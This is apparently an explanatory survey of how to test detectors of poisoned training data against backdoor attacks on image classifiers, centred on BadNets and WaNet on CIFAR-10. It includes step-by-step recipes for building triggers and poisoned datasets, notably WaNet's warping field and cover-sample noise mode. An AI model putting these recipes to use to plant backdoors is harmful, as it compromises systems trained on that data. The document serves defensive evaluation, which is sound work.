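# Testing detectors of poisoned training data against backdoor attacks on image classifiers

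## Poisoned training data, triggers and the detectors that look for them

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker plants altered images, called poisoned samples, in the training data. The trained classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures, but assigns a class chosen by the attacker, called the target class, to any picture that carries a particular change, such as a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight warp. That change is the trigger, and the classifier's learned response to it is the backdoor.

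The first backdoor attacks on neural networks appeared in 2017 and the first defences a year later. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published since then. One family of defences, dataset-level detectors, tries to find the poisoned samples before anyone uses the classifier. To test such a detector, a researcher must poison a dataset, withhold the list of altered images from the detector, and then compare the detector's output with that list.

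### How a classifier learns a backdoor

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes the usual training procedure, which starts from images with known labels. A loss function measures how far the classifier's output is from each label, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the sum of these losses. The developer then measures accuracy on labelled images not used in training.

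CIFAR-10 is the dataset that defence papers use most. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally into ten classes, including airplanes, birds and horses. The training set has 50,000 images, 5,000 per class, and the test set has 10,000.

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, poisoned this training set in the simplest known way, which follows BadNets. At the lowest rate tested, 1% of the training images (500 of them) received a solid white square of 3 by 3 pixels near the bottom-right corner. None of the 500 belonged to class 0, and Tamang relabelled all of them as class 0. Nothing about the training algorithm changed. Only the sum that it minimises did, and Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write that sum in two parts:

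total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over clean images + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over poisoned samples

Here f is the classifier, L the loss, x a clean image with label y, and x̃ an image with the trigger and the target label t. The objects in the 500 poisoned samples don't help reduce the second part, because the classifier learns the correct labels for such objects from thousands of clean images. But all 500 samples contain the square. If the classifier treats the square as strong evidence for class 0, the second part shrinks, and the first part barely increases because clean images do not contain the square.

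Tamang's results support this. The poisoned classifier assigned 91.7% of triggered test images from other classes to class 0, while a classifier trained on unpoisoned data did so for 3.9%. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 76.8%, against 77.9% without poisoning. That gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so a developer who checks only this accuracy would see nothing wrong. Both accuracies are low because the network was small and trained for only ten passes over the data. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 95% on clean CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard network.

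Backdoor attacks also work on classifiers other than neural networks and with inconspicuous triggers. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports backdoors in simpler classifiers, including random forests and linear support vector machines. On two datasets of small greyscale images, the classifiers assigned at least 96.7% of triggered images to the target class in every condition. On the easier dataset, handwritten digits, clean accuracy changed by at most 1.15 percentage points. In *A Benchmark Study of Backdoor Poisoning for DNN Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) changed a single pixel in each of 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images. This was enough to create a backdoor, with no appreciable loss of clean accuracy.

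Some researchers go further and hold that poisoned samples are easier to learn than clean ones, a difference that a detector could use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) started from that idea in *PSBD* and found it only partly right. With a BadNets patch, the trained model was clearly more certain about poisoned samples than about clean images. With WaNet, which warps the image slightly, the model was sometimes as uncertain about poisoned samples as about clean images, or more uncertain.

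Dirty-label attacks, such as Tamang's, change the labels of poisoned samples. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking labels finds no error. Some attacks also plant cover samples, which carry a trigger or a similar change but keep their true label. Yang and colleagues tested WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned and another 10% used as cover samples.

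### What the attacker controls and what the defender knows

The original BadNets paper assumes a stronger attacker than the one dataset-level detectors face. In its scenario, a user outsources all of the training to a company and accepts the model if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A dishonest company could poison the data, but it could also change the training settings or write the parameters by hand, and inspecting the dataset doesn't protect against either.

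Guo and colleagues call that situation full control and distinguish it from partial control, in which the attacker supplies data and someone else trains the model. For instance, the attacker might put poisoned images on the internet and wait for a developer to collect them. Dataset-level detection makes sense only under partial control. In Yang and colleagues' current version of this threat model, a malicious contributor can modify some of the training images and, if the attack requires it, their labels, but has no influence over the victim model (the classifier trained on the poisoned data without any defence) or how it is trained.

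The defender holds the entire training set and can train any model on it, in any way. The defender does not know whether there was an attack, how many images it affected, what the trigger looks like, or which class is the target. Li and colleagues also treat the classes the poisoned samples came from as unknown. A detector that needs any of these facts as an input solves an easier problem than a real defender faces.

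Most current detectors use a clean reference set of trusted images, so the defender must have a source of images that the attacker could not reach. Yang and colleagues allow 30 labelled images per class by default, or 300 for CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues need no labels, but their clean set for CIFAR-10 was 5% as large as the training set (2,500 images). Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, calibrate their detector on 100 clean images in most experiments and assume that the attacker cannot tamper with them. Xiang and colleagues address the harder case in which the defender cannot identify any images that are certain to be clean.

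The usual threat model also covers only a narrow range of aims for the attacker. Yang and colleagues consider a single target class, and Lin and colleagues exclude attacks with several triggers or several targets.

### The basic measures

Five quantities appear in nearly every test. The table's values for poison rate, clean accuracy and attack success rate come from Tamang's 1% attack. Its two detection rates come from Yang and colleagues' test of their detector, SCR, against a BadNets attack at the same poison rate. These detection rates are averages over ten runs, converted here to approximate counts.

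| Measure | Formula | Example on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | poisoned samples ÷ all training images | 500 ÷ 50,000 = 1% |
| Clean accuracy | correctly classified unaltered test images ÷ all unaltered test images | 76.8% |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | triggered test images assigned to the target class ÷ all triggered test images, target class left out | 91.7% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | flagged poisoned samples ÷ all poisoned samples | 491 ÷ 500 = 98.2% |
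| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged clean images ÷ all clean training images | 505 ÷ 49,500 = 1.02% |

Some papers report the true negative rate, the share of clean images that the detector does not flag. The FPR is one minus this rate.

When all the poisoned samples end up in one class, as they do in most attacks, the poison rate understates how much of that class is poisoned. Write p for the poison rate and q for the target class's original share of the dataset. Tamang works out that the poisoned share of the target class is p/(q + p) after a dirty-label attack that relabels images from other classes. With q = 0.10, a poison rate of 1% means that 9.1% of the target class is poisoned, and a rate of 10% means that half of it is. In a clean-label attack the class does not grow, so the poisoned share is p/q, and a poison rate of 1% means that 10% of the class is poisoned. The poison rate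 of a clean-label attack therefore cannot exceed q. Abad and colleagues point out that in CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, poisoning every image of the target class yields a poison rate of only 1%.

The poison rate also depends on whether the attacker alters existing images or adds new ones. Xiang and colleagues added their 1,000 poisoned samples to the full 50,000 clean images, so the poison rate was 1,000 ÷ 51,000, or just under 2%, and a sixth of the images in the target class were poisoned.

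The ASR depends on which test images are counted. Guo and colleagues exclude images that belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the rate over the whole test distribution. Under the second definition, a good classifier with no backdoor scores close to 10% on CIFAR-10 because it correctly classifies the images of the target class.

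The TPR is undefined for a dataset that contains no poison, but the FPR can still be measured. Running a detector on unpoisoned data is the only way to learn how often it raises a false alarm. Abad and colleagues found that most defence papers do not discuss what happens when the defence is applied to a clean model.

### Three places to look for a backdoor

A defender can inspect the training set, the trained model or each image that arrives once the model is in use. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) stress in *OCGEC* that the choice depends on what the defender can access. Someone who downloads a finished classifier often gets only its parameters, so they cannot inspect the training set, only the model or the incoming images.

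Model-level methods test whether a given classifier contains a backdoor, and some then try to remove it by changing the parameters, which is called model repair. Input-level methods try to detect the trigger in each incoming image and reject or clean the image before the classifier labels it. They have to be fast because they run on every image. A dataset-level detector can take hours and, if it works, allows the defender to train a model without the poisoned data, which the other two kinds of method do not.

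The distinction between dataset-level and model-level detectors is blurred, because many dataset-level detectors, including SCR, first train a classifier on the suspect data, along with any poisoned images in it. They then study how that classifier responds to each training image, and the defender discards it afterwards. Surveys may therefore categorise the same detector differently. Abad and colleagues sort defences by stage and list Spectral Signatures, one of the oldest dataset-level detectors, as an in-training method. In their count, less than 5% of defences act purely before training, and nearly 60% act on a finished model.

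### A verdict, a class or a list

Dataset-level methods differ in their output, which may be a verdict on whether the whole set is poisoned, the name of a suspected class, or a list of suspected samples. A defender who must decide whether to trust a supplier wants the verdict, while one who plans to train on the data needs the list of samples.

SCR gives each class a score for how strongly its images share an unexplained deviation from clean reference images, and it examines individual samples only in classes whose score stands far above the rest. If no class stands out, it flags nothing, which amounts to judging the set clean. This happened on the unpoisoned versions of all three datasets in the study. When Yang and colleagues switched off the class-level step, the average TPR stayed almost the same, but the average FPR rose from under 2% to between 47% and 63%.

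Spectral Signatures, by contrast, removes images without testing whether an attack took place. It uses the trained model to rank the images in each class by how unusual they are, then removes the highest-ranked ones. According to Guo and colleagues, the share removed is 1.5 times a preset fraction. With that fraction at 10%, the method removes 750 images from each CIFAR-10 class, or 7,500 in all, even if none are poisoned.

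The evidence from Xiang and colleagues is not encouraging for this approach, though one can defend it as a precaution that sacrifices little where data are plentiful. To catch a meaningful share of their single-pixel poison with Spectral Signatures, they had to set a threshold that flagged half of all clean images. The method still failed to stop the attack, and clean accuracy fell somewhat even though they started with 5,000 images per class.

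A detector can also flag images in a clean dataset, so a non-empty list of flagged images does not prove that the data was poisoned. One detector in Tamang's study splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it is small enough. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it flagged nothing in three of five training runs, but 1,731 and 1,499 images in the other two. Tamang has no explanation for the difference.

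### The chain of a full test

The purpose of all this is a classifier without a backdoor, and a list of suspects is still some way from that. A full test has six links:

1. Poison a dataset, keeping a record of the poisoned samples.
2. Train the victim model and confirm that the attack works.
3. Run the detector and compute its TPR and FPR.
4. Filter the dataset by removing the flagged images.
5. Retrain a fresh classifier on what remains.
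6. Attack again, measuring the new classifier's ASR and clean accuracy.

The second link matters because finding traces of an attack that never worked proves little. In their main comparisons, Yang and colleagues kept only attacks with an attack success rate (ASR) above 80%, and Lin and colleagues required 90%.

The last two links test whether the poison a detector misses can still teach the backdoor, which the TPR does not measure. In the BadNets example, a TPR of 98.2% leaves about nine poisoned samples in the training set. Whether those are enough depends on the attack and the model, and the direct way to find out is to retrain and try the trigger. A careful test also retrains on comparison sets. Yang and colleagues used an oracle filter, which removes exactly the samples known to be poisoned, and a random filter, which removes as many images from each class as SCR did but chooses them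 at random.

Xiang and colleagues tested in this order in 2019, measuring detection rates first and retraining afterwards. Many reports stop before retraining, at the detector's list or the filtered dataset. Tamang's study ends with detection. In their main text, Lin and colleagues measure performance by TPR and FPR and do not report results for a model retrained on the filtered data. Other papers report only the results after retraining, which hides how much poison the detector missed. Both kinds of omission appear in Guo and colleagues' summary of four dataset-level defences. It lists results after removal but no detection rates for Spectral Signatures and a clustering method from the same year, and detection rates but no results after removal for a defence against clean-label attacks. Only the method of Xiang and colleagues has both.

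## Building the attacks for a test

To test a detector, a researcher first poisons a dataset, choosing what the trigger looks like, which images receive it, how many there are, and how the victim model trains on them. Papers usually summarize these choices with the name of an attack, such as BadNets or WaNet. The same name can cover versions so different that a detector does well on one and badly on another.

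### BadNets: a pattern, a corner and a new label

Gu and colleagues built their first backdoors in a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of greyscale images. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that the bottom-right corner is dark in every clean image, then placed the trigger there so that no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor. They picked training images at random, made copies with the trigger, gave the copies the label they wanted the network to learn, and added them to the training set.

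This procedure keeps the original images in the training set, so for every poisoned copy, the set also contains the same image of the digit without the trigger and with its true label. Later tests usually overwrite the chosen images instead of adding copies.

Gu and colleagues showed in 2017 that the method works. Their clean network was 99.5% accurate. They tried all 90 attacks that turn one digit into another, and in the least successful, 0.09% of triggered images did not receive the attacker's label. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. A harder attack, meant to make the network classify every triggered digit as the next digit up, worked on more than 99% of triggered images. In some runs, training converged only after they changed the step size or the number of images per update, which an attacker who only supplies data could not do.

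They then used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. They added the trigger to stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained networks classified between 90% and 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% without the attack. When they put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

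"BadNets" now refers to the general method, usually with one target class for all triggered images, and the trigger pattern varies from paper to paper. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) used a 2×2-pixel square on CIFAR-10 and a 32×32-pixel Apple logo on larger photographs. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) used a 3×3-pixel black-and-white grid.

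### WaNet: a warp as the trigger

A patch adds something visible to the picture. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) proposed slightly moving the existing pixels instead, arguing that people are poor at noticing small geometric distortions and neural networks are good at it. For an image h pixels high and w pixels wide, the attacker creates the warp as follows.

1. Spread a control grid of k × k points evenly over the image. At each point, draw a horizontal and a vertical displacement at random between −1 and 1. Call the resulting array A.
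2. Set the strength s by rescaling the array so that its average absolute value is s: P = s · A / mean(|A|).
3. Upsample P to a displacement for every pixel, using bicubic interpolation, which fits a smooth surface through the control points: M₀ = ↑P, an array of size h × w × 2.
4. Clip any displacement that points outside the image: M = φ(M₀). This is the warping field.
5. Warp the image: x̃ = W(x, M). Each pixel of the new image takes its colour from the old image at the position that M indicates. If that position lies between pixels, W takes a weighted average of its neighbours.

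Nguyen and Tran used k = 4 and s = 0.5. Thirty-two random numbers then determine the whole trigger, and a typical displacement is a fraction of a pixel. They judged the warp almost invisible for k below 6 and s below 0.75. Very small values weaken the attack, because the poisoned samples then act in training like clean images with wrong labels.

The attacker samples the warping field once and applies it to every poisoned sample and, later, to every image meant to activate the backdoor. Some papers still call WaNet sample-specific. The displacements are the same for all images, but the resulting change in pixel values depends on the image. For example, warping changes the pixels around a sharp edge a lot but barely changes those in a plain sky.

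### The noise mode

Networks trained on these poisoned samples alone learned the backdoor, but Nguyen and Tran found that they were responding to small pixel-level artefacts of warping in general rather than to the intended trigger. They examined the networks with Neural Cleanse, a model-level method that looks, for each class, for the smallest patch that pushes any image into that class. For the target class, it found only a few scattered points, so it detected the backdoor easily.

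Their remedy was to include images with a different warp and the correct label. Each training image falls at random into one of three modes. In the table, y is the true label, t the target class, and R a new random displacement for each pixel, between −1 and 1. (The paper's text calls this noise Gaussian, but its formula draws it uniformly.)

| Mode | Share of images | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
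| Clean | 70% | x | y |
| Attack | 10% | W(x, M) | t |
| Noise | 20% | W(x, M + R) | y |

The noise images are cover samples. They train the network to ignore warping in general and to link only the particular field M to the target class. With them in the training set, the patch that Neural Cleanse found for the target class looked like the one for a clean network, so the method did not flag the network.

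On CIFAR-10, the finished network classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and assigned 99.55% of triggered images to the target class. It also classified 93.55% of images with a randomised warp correctly, which confirms that the noise mode worked. The choice of field hardly mattered, as the attack success rate averaged 99.40% over eight random fields.

### Could people see the warp?

Nguyen and Tran tested this with 25 traffic-sign images from GTSRB, a German dataset. For each of five attacks, they mixed triggered versions of the 25 images with the originals. Forty people learned how the attack works and then judged whether each image was genuine. This gave 2,000 answers per attack, and the fooling rate is the share that were wrong.

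When people tried to tell genuine images from altered ones, they were wrong 28.0% of the time for WaNet, which warps the image. For the other four attacks, which used a patch, a blended picture, stripes and a fake reflection, they were wrong between 2.6% and 7.7% of the time. In the WaNet test, people mistook 38.6% of the warped images for genuine ones and 17.4% of the genuine images for warped ones.

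WaNet was clearly the hardest of the five to spot, but "imperceptible" in the paper's title is an overstatement. Participants caught 61% of the warped images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Traffic signs may have made the warping easier to see. In the two warped images that people detected most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved, and photographs of frogs or horses contain few shapes so regular. Participants had also been told what to look for, unlike a person skimming 50,000 training images.

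### Running WaNet as data poisoning alone

Nguyen and Tran designed WaNet for a third party who controls the whole training process and hands over a finished model. This attacker is stronger than the data supplier whom dataset-level detectors face, and Hou and colleagues therefore list WaNet among the attacks that control training. Because they assume this attacker, Nguyen and Tran left defences that inspect training data out of their main experiments. They report one trial in an appendix, where they computed Spectral Signatures scores for 5,000 clean images and 1,172 warped ones, and the scores of the two groups overlapped completely.

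WaNet needs only altered images and labels, however. A tester can assign each image to a mode once, save the result, and train a victim model on the fixed dataset in the ordinary way. The attacker then can't draw new random warps on every pass through the data. Yang and colleagues ran WaNet on three datasets without control over training, and each time kept the original ratio of two cover samples to each poisoned one.

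Huang and colleagues also allowed the attacker to change only the data. With 5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and WaNet's default settings, the attack success rate was 98.64%. On a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the default settings failed, and the team had to search for new ones, which brought the rate to 96.22%. A tester who moves WaNet to a new dataset therefore can't assume that the default settings will produce a backdoor.

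### The same name, a different result

It is easy to leave out the noise images when turning WaNet into a data-poisoning attack, and a disagreement between two papers suggests that omitting them can change a detector's result considerably. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector called MSPC, which multiplies the pixel values in part of an image by increasing factors and flags the image if the classifier's answer mostly stays the same. Hou and colleagues later ran MSPC's published code with its default settings on their own poisoned data. Both papers tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 10%.

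The table includes the AUROC, which is the area under the curve of the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the detection threshold varies. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for random guessing.

| MSPC's result | Pal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet: AUROC | 0.933 | 0.747 |
| WaNet: TPR | 87.9% | 55.1% |
| WaNet: FPR | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| BadNets: AUROC | 0.951 | 0.980 |
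| BadNets: TPR | 100% | 100% |
| BadNets: FPR | 15.6% | 14.4% |

With 5,000 poisoned samples in the training set, MSPC missed about 600 in the first WaNet test and about 2,250 in the second. Hou and colleagues used the noise mode and suspect the MSPC paper tested plain WaNet.

The BadNets rows support them to some extent. MSPC did about equally well on BadNets in both papers, so a general mistake in rerunning the code is unlikely. A weak attack can't explain the gap either, since WaNet's attack success rate was 98.5% in one paper and 99.7% in the other. Nguyen and Tran's finding about artefacts also makes the explanation plausible, because it means the plain and noise-mode victims respond to different features of a warped image.

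Besides the noise mode, the two tests also differed in data augmentation, the random flips and crops that developers commonly apply during training. Pal and colleagues trained their victims without it because it can weaken an attack, while Hou and colleagues used it. MSPC was also unstable on WaNet in its own paper. Its TPR had a standard deviation of 17 points over three runs, and since TPR cannot exceed 100%, at least one run must have come in below 70%. The 0.19 drop in AUROC in the rerun is harder to attribute to chance, because AUROC varied by only about 0.02 between runs. I would be more confident in my reading of these numbers if a test had switched only the noise mode on and off.

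### What the other standard attacks add

BadNets and WaNet leave several kinds of trigger untested, and most studies add attacks to cover them. The Blended attack mixes a second picture into the whole image:

x̃ = (1 − λ) · x + λ · t

Here t is the trigger picture and λ is its weight. Huang and colleagues used a Hello Kitty picture on CIFAR-10 with λ = 0.1, so a pixel with brightness 200 under a trigger pixel with brightness 50 becomes 185. The trigger is faint and has no specific location, which makes it hard to detect with methods that rely on a small, strong patch. MSPC developed from a method that brightens the whole image and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. In Pal and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, the earlier method had an AUROC of 0.83 for BadNets and 0.50 for Blended, which is no better than guessing. Brightening turns many pixels pure white, and when brightness is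 multiplied by seven, the blended picture has practically vanished.

Sample-specific attacks give each image its own trigger. SSBA, for example, adds an invisible pattern using a technique for hiding messages in pictures. A detector that searches for pixels shared by all poisoned samples therefore finds none. The effect on a given detector is hard to predict. When Yang and colleagues poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10, a detector called FLARE found 99.7% of the poisoned samples from an attack that alters image frequencies, but only 0.9% of those from SSBA.

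In clean-label attacks, the poisoned images keep their correct labels. These attacks are harder to carry out, because the classifier can learn to recognise an image labelled "horse" from the horse itself and has little reason to learn the trigger. The label-consistent attack first distorts the image to make its natural features less useful, then adds the trigger. The SIG attack adds a wave pattern to images of the target class. Huang and colleagues warn that clean-label attacks tend to perform worse than dirty-label ones and sometimes create no backdoor.

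Clean-label attacks are still worth the effort in a test because a detector that catches dirty-label attacks can miss them. On CIFAR-10, the detector AGPD found at least 95% of the poisoned samples in seven of Yang and colleagues' eight dirty-label attacks. It found none of the poisoned samples in three of the four clean-label attacks and all of them in the fourth. Yang and colleagues also included Adap-Blend and TaCT, which use cover samples to make poisoned samples harder to separate from clean ones.

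BadNets, the simplest attack to build, can be harder to detect than attacks with subtler triggers. At a poison rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, FLARE found 97.8% of the poisoned samples from Blended but only 7.0% of those from BadNets. A researcher who drops BadNets once a detector handles subtler triggers could miss this kind of failure.

### Choosing the poison rate

A high poison rate makes the backdoor reliable but gives a detector many similar images to find. A low rate is more realistic for an attacker who controls a small part of the data, but the model may not learn the backdoor. Reports of WaNet on CIFAR-10 include both high and low rates.

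| Test | Poison rate | Poisoned samples | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 0.5% | 250 | 3.9% |
| Hou and colleagues | 1% | 500 | 28.6% |
| Hou and colleagues | 2% | 1,000 | above 80% |
| Huang and colleagues | 5% | 2,500 | 98.6% |
| Pal and colleagues | 10% | 5,000 | 98.5% |

In Hou and colleagues' tests, the attack was almost useless with 250 poisoned samples and reliable with 1,000. Several papers use a default poisoning rate of 10%, which is far above that range and poisons half of the target class. Results at that rate are therefore weak evidence of how well a detector would work against a careful attacker who plants as few images as possible.

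The same poisoning rate can have different effects on different datasets. Yang and colleagues used WaNet at 1% on CIFAR-100 and kept it because its ASR was above 80%, whereas Hou and colleagues reached only 28.6% at the same rate on CIFAR-10. Class size may explain much of this difference. Both datasets have 50,000 training images, so a 1% rate gives 500 poisoned samples in each. Those samples make up about 9% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but half of it in CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 clean images. The two studies also trained their victim models separately, so other settings may have contributed.

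A test should use more than one overall poisoning rate and state the poisoned share of the target class for each. Yang and colleagues give both figures for clean-label attacks. Most of their overall rates are 1% or 5%. The lowest is 0.1%, in a clean-label attack on CIFAR-100 that poisons 10% of the target class.

### Checking that the victim model has the backdoor

If the attack has failed on the victim model, the results that follow can be misleading, and usually in the defence's favour.

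WaNet at 0.5% had an ASR of 3.9% with no defence. A filter that removed nothing would therefore leave a retrained model with an ASR of about 4%, and a paper that reported only that figure could present the filter as a successful defence. Reporting the ASR before and after filtering prevents this mistake, as does comparing the filter with a random one.

Detection rates need the same care, because they depend on which triggered images are counted. Hou and colleagues designed their detector mainly to screen images sent to a trained model. When they tested it on the two weak WaNet victims, they first discarded the triggered images that failed to reach the target class. That is reasonable for a screening method, since a trigger that has no effect does no harm. But at a poison rate of 0.5%, the scores then cover only about one triggered image in 25. Discarding such images would be harder to justify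 for a dataset-level detector, because a poisoned sample that has no effect on one victim may still contribute to a backdoor in another model trained on the data.

Tests usually require a minimum attack success rate (ASR), such as the 80% that Yang and colleagues used. Without such a rule, an average over attacks would reflect both the detector's performance and the attacks' failures. However, the rule has drawbacks, and their effects are uneven.

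Clean-label attacks, which leave labels unchanged, are affected most. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, three of the four clean-label attacks did not reach an 80% success rate in the configurations that Yang and colleagues tried. The averages therefore cover nine attacks instead of twelve, and only one of the nine is clean-label, so the evidence on how well the detector handles clean-label poison in datasets with many classes comes from a single attack.

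The threshold also excludes backdoors that are unreliable but still dangerous. If each attempt has an independent 28.6% chance of success, an attacker who can submit three different images has a probability of 1 − 0.714³, or 64%, of getting at least one through. Such weak backdoors tend to come from low poison rates, where a detector has the fewest poisoned examples to work with.

The ASR depends on how the victim was trained as well as on the poisoned data. Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings to make some of their attacks work. Pal and colleagues left out augmentation and lost some clean accuracy; their WaNet victim reached 88.2%, compared with 94.8% for Hou and colleagues' victim. A dataset that fails the 80% test with one network and training schedule may pass it with another, and the defender who receives the data has not yet decided which to use.

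## How the detectors find poisoned images

Most detectors examine how a classifier trained on the suspect data responds to each training image. Feature-based detectors use the values the classifier computes internally for each image. Behaviour-based detectors use its predictions to measure, for example, how soon it learns an image's label or whether its prediction changes when the image or the classifier is altered. Every method relies on an assumption about how poisoned images differ from clean ones, so it can miss attacks that violate that assumption.

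A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's. The numbers at a layer near the end make up the image's feature vector. Images that the network treats alike have similar feature vectors, even if their pixels are very different. Feature-based detectors assume that the trigger makes the feature vectors of poisoned samples differ from those of clean images in the target class.

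### Spectral Signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that a trigger is strong evidence for the target class, so training should amplify it in the features. Their detector treats each class separately:

1. Compute the feature vector hᵢ of every image in the class.
2. Subtract the class mean h̄ from each vector, which centres the class on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector v, the direction of length 1 along which the centred vectors spread out most.
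4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((hᵢ − h̄) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, up to a share of 1.5ε, where ε is the defender's upper limit for the poisoned share.

Suppose a class has ten images, two of them poisoned, and each image's feature vector has only two numbers. Suppose also that the class mean and v are both (0.6, 0.8).

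| Images | Feature vector | After centring | Distance along v | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 clean | (1, 0) | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 clean | (−1, 0) | (−1.6, −0.8) | −1.6 | 2.56 |
| 2 clean | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 clean | (0, −1) | (−0.6, −1.8) | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| 2 poisoned | (3, 4) | (2.4, 3.2) | 4.0 | 16.00 |

With ε = 0.2, the detector removes both poisoned samples and one clean image from the fourth row. The singular values, which measure the spread along each direction, are 6.6 and 2. Without the poisoned samples, both values would be 2, so these samples create the direction the detector uses to find them.

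The same effect is weaker in real features. When Tran and colleagues added airplanes with one altered pixel to the CIFAR-10 birds and labelled them as birds, the largest singular value rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the second largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207. In the same experiment with cars labelled as cats, the largest value rose from 1,017 to 1,884.

They also proved a condition under which the method works. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean features of the clean and poisoned images, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. If

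‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off along v misplaces less than a share ε of each group. In the example, the squared distance is 25 and the right-hand side is 6 × 0.5/0.2 = 15, so the condition holds. If only 5% of the class were poisoned, the right-hand side would be 60. Rare poison therefore has to lie further from the clean images before the guarantee applies, and so does poison in a class with varied images. To test the effect of variety, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets". The detector still removed every poisoned sample in all eight runs with pets as the target class.

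The proof requires ε to be below one half, and a poison rate of 10% on CIFAR-10 reaches that limit because half of the target class is then poisoned. If six more poisoned samples are added to the example, making eight of each kind, the mean lies midway between the two groups. Every poisoned sample then scores 6.25, and four of the eight clean images score more than 9. When Li and colleagues compared PSBD with older detectors at a 10% rate, Spectral Signatures flagged 38.9% of the BadNets poison and 51.2% of the clean images, which is worse than choosing at random.

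At lower rates, the assumption is more plausible for BadNets than for WaNet. Every BadNets sample contains the same patch, so their features share an obvious component. WaNet's warp changes the pixels of each image differently, and its cover samples stop the network from treating warping in general as evidence for the target class. The network must still represent the particular warp, but that component need not be large compared with ordinary variation. The overlapping scores that Nguyen and Tran reported for WaNet are consistent with this explanation.

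The choice of layer also matters. The computation failed on raw pixels, and Tran and colleagues reported results for the layer at which the method had removed the most poison on average. A defender can't choose a layer that way without knowing which images are poisoned.

### Clusters, whitening and split classes

Activation clustering uses similar feature vectors but tests whether a class falls into two groups. It places two centres among the vectors, assigns each image to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its images, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Gao, Peng and colleagues describe in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* how to use a criterion such as the silhouette score to decide whether the class is suspect. This score compares an image's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. The smaller group is the suspected poison.

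The method needs no trusted images, but the poisoned images must be a minority of their class, which again rules out a 10% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10. It also splits a clean class in two, perhaps by viewpoint or background, so the criterion determines whether it flags clean images. The expected results against BadNets and WaNet are the same as for Spectral Signatures, since both methods need a clear gap between clean and poisoned features.

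SPECTRE addresses the case in which the gap exists but natural variation hides it. It rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, an operation called whitening:

zᵢ = Σ^(−1/2) (hᵢ − μ)

Here μ and Σ are estimates of the clean images' mean and covariance. Suppose clean images have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and poisoned images make up a tenth of the class and are shifted by 5 along the second direction. The shift adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 25 = 2.25 to the variance there, raising it to 3.25. Spectral Signatures would still use the first direction and miss the poison. After whitening, the variances are 1 and 3.25, so the second direction has the larger variance.

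Whitening works only if the estimates describe the clean images. An ordinary estimate from the whole class would include the poison, and whitening would then shrink the variance of 3.25 to 1 and erase the signal. SPECTRE uses robust estimates, which a minority of outliers can't change much. In principle, SPECTRE has a better chance against WaNet than Spectral Signatures, because a small shift is enough if clean images vary little in that direction.

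Sources disagree about what SPECTRE needs. Gao and colleagues say it requires both clean data and the poison rate. Yang and colleagues ran it without clean images but gave it the target class and the number of poisoned samples, so its scores in their comparison rely on information a real defender wouldn't have.

SCAn borrows information across classes. It splits each feature vector into two parts:

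feature vector = class identity + variation

In Gao and colleagues' example of face photographs, the identity is the person and the variation might be a smile. SCAn assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class. If two identities plus this shared variation describe a class much better than one identity does, SCAn treats the class as poisoned. Because it models variation separately, it can detect a backdoor that works only on images from one source class. But it needs some clean data, and Gao and colleagues report that it fails when the trigger changes from image to image. BadNets should produce a clear second identity. WaNet is less certain to do so, because it applies the same warping field to every image but the resulting pixel changes differ.

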